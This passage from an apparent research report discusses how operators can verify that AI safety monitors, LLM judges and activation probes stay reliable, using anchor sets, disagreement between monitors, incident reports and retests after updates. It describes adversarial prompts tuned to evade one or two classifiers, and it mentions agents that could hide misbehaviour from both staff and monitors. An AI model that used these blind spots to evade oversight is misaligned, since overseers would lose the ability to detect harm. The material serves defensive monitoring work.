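Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most experiments, and a stricter limit would make these delays longer. The average error rate since the start also reacts slowly after a long period with few errors. If a monitor's error rate is 5% for 10,000 steps and then rises to 15%, the average takes another 10,000 steps to reach 10%. An operator could restart the average at each model update.

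### When the judge itself changes

A company may rent its judge from a provider that updates it without notice. If the judge becomes stricter, the monitored system seems to get worse. Li distinguishes a change in the judge from a change in the system by using anchors, a fixed set of cases with human labels that the current judge scores again at regular intervals. Changes in users or in the monitored system can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changes, the judge has changed.

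Li tested this on judges that rate the quality of answers, not their safety. A sequential betting test on the anchors detected a real version change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the monitored system. When a stricter scoring prompt set off the main alarm too, the method correctly attributed the alarm to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. A common method, which repeats an ordinary significance test after each new score, raised alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

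If both alarms go off close together, Li's rule always attributes them to the judge, so a real fault in the system at the same time could go unnoticed for a while. The anchors also can't reveal errors on kinds of cases they don't include.

### Disagreement between monitors

Running two monitors on the same traffic requires no labels, only extra computation. Whenever they disagree about whether a case is harmful, exactly one of them is wrong, so if they disagree on 5% of cases, their error rates must add up to at least 5%. The disagreements don't show which monitor is wrong, and even if the two agree on everything, both may be making the same mistakes.

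Leong tested disagreement between models on 49 harmful prompts that an automated search had altered until the DeBERTa classifier scored them as safe. Llama Guard flagged 37 of them, and Text-Moderation flagged 46. GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of 49 adversarial prompts and wrongly flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless ones. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, that rate would produce 7,000 false flags a day to check.

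In those tests the attack targeted only one classifier. When Leong let the attack use both classifiers' scores, it ended with both scores below 0.5 on 11 of 20 prompts. Disagreement between the classifiers is therefore better at revealing attackers who don't know about the second classifier than those who do.

Different monitors also tend to make the same mistakes without any attack. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language-model judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

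10 / (1 + 9 · 0.21) ≈ 3.5

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful cases and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful cases get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, 2.9% do.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds even more overlap, and its best single judge did better than the whole panel. Using a different kind of model may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with models built for making decisions, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The overlap may also be growing, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

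*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that LLM judges overrate models weaker than themselves, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. An operator can use a small labelled set to measure how often its own monitor and judge make the same mistakes, but the result may not hold for new kinds of cases.

### Incident reports

Users, employees and outside researchers sometimes report harm that a monitor should have caught. These reports are easy to collect and describe real events, but they arrive after the harm and cover only what somebody noticed.

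OpenAI has compared its monitor for internal coding agents with employee reports. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months and flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. It also raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many of them from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, and none at the highest level.

As with Anthropic's four known incidents, the strength of this evidence about recall depends on the number of reports. If the monitor flagged all of 20 reported cases, recall would be at least 86% with 95% confidence, provided those cases were a random sample. But employees are more likely to report blatant misbehaviour, which is also easier for a monitor to catch. An agent that hid what it was doing could escape both employees and the monitor, so the absence of top-level alerts is weak evidence that nothing serious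 happened.

A report about something the monitor didn't flag is more informative than one about something it did. A single confirmed miss proves that the monitor has a gap, and the operator can write new planted cases based on that miss.

### Retesting after every model update

A developer can rerun its old labelled prompts before releasing an update, as Duan recommends after any fine-tuning. The case for doing so holds across the definitions of a large loss that Duan tested. As the cut-off for a large drop in AUC moved from 0.03 to 0.07, the share of cases with such a drop stayed above 35% for every kind of fine-tuning and below 7% for quantization. Developers with many probes can start with the ones Duan's predictor ranks as most likely to fail.

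Using the same prompts before and after an update makes the test more precise. Suppose a probe catches 180 of 200 harmful prompts before the update and 160 after it, because it now misses 26 that it used to catch and catches 6 that it used to miss. The standard error of the 10-point fall is about 2.7 percentage points, compared with 3.5 if the developer had used two separate sets of 200.

The test should also include harmless prompts, scored at the deployed threshold, to catch a rise in false positives. It takes the most work when the monitor reads the model's own responses, because people have to label new responses after each update. Passing the test shows only that the update didn't worsen the monitor's performance on the old prompts, not whether users now send different ones.

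### A combined check after fine-tuning

Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot and keeps using an activation probe that flags requests for help with cyberattacks. Before the update, 1% of conversations were harmful. The probe caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. The company also has a judge that catches 95% of known kinds of harmful request and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the probe and the judge make mistakes independently.

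The company runs 200 known harmful cases before release and again in the live system. It compares 10,000 new probe scores with 10,000 old ones using a KS test, and has the judge read the same 10,000 new conversations. People read 1,000 chosen at random. The table shows the results to expect in three situations:

| Signal | Before the update | Inputs change harmlessly | Probe's recall falls to 60% | New kind of harm, 0.5% of traffic |
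|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known harmful cases flagged, of 200 | 180 | 180 | 120 | 180 |
| KS test on scores | no alarm | alarm | depends on harmless scores | no alarm |
| Probe passes, judge flags, of 10,000 | 29 | 29 | 58 | 29 |
| Harmful cases that both miss, found by people in 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Incident reports | none | none | possible, later | possible, later |

The harmless change might be many programmers asking ordinary coding questions that score slightly higher than usual but stay below the threshold. Only the drift test raises an alert. After checking that the human sample contains nothing unexpected, the company can keep the probe and update the reference window.

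When the probe goes stale, the known cases show it most clearly, and they show it before release. The KS test may miss the change, because a shift confined to the harmful 1% of conversations is smaller than the test's critical value, which is 1.9 percentage points for these windows. The judge also helps, because it still detects harmful conversations that the probe now misses. The company can then realign or retrain the probe and compare the new version with the old one before switching.

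The new kind of harm doesn't change any of the automated signals. The known cases don't include it, the judge and the probe both classify it as harmless, and it is too rare for the KS test to detect. Only the human reviewers have a good chance of finding it. They would find five cases on average, and the chance of finding none is below 1%.

The corrected estimate wouldn't be conclusive, because it would rise only from 1.0% to about 1.5%, with a standard error of 0.3 points. The five conversations are much stronger evidence, because before the update people would have found only about one harmful case that both models missed in every 20,000 conversations.

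The company shouldn't wait for an alarm before asking people to read anything. *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018) proposes running a label-free test first and requesting labels only to confirm its alarms. This saves labels and removes many false alarms, but if the first test misses a change, the method never requests labels to check for it. *Regime-Conditional Verification* follows a similar sequence and accepts that it can miss a loss of accuracy that doesn't move its label-free signal.

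A regular human sample can also miss rare harms. If the new kind of harm made up 0.01% of conversations instead of 0.5%, people who read 1,000 conversations would have a 90% chance of finding none. They would have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
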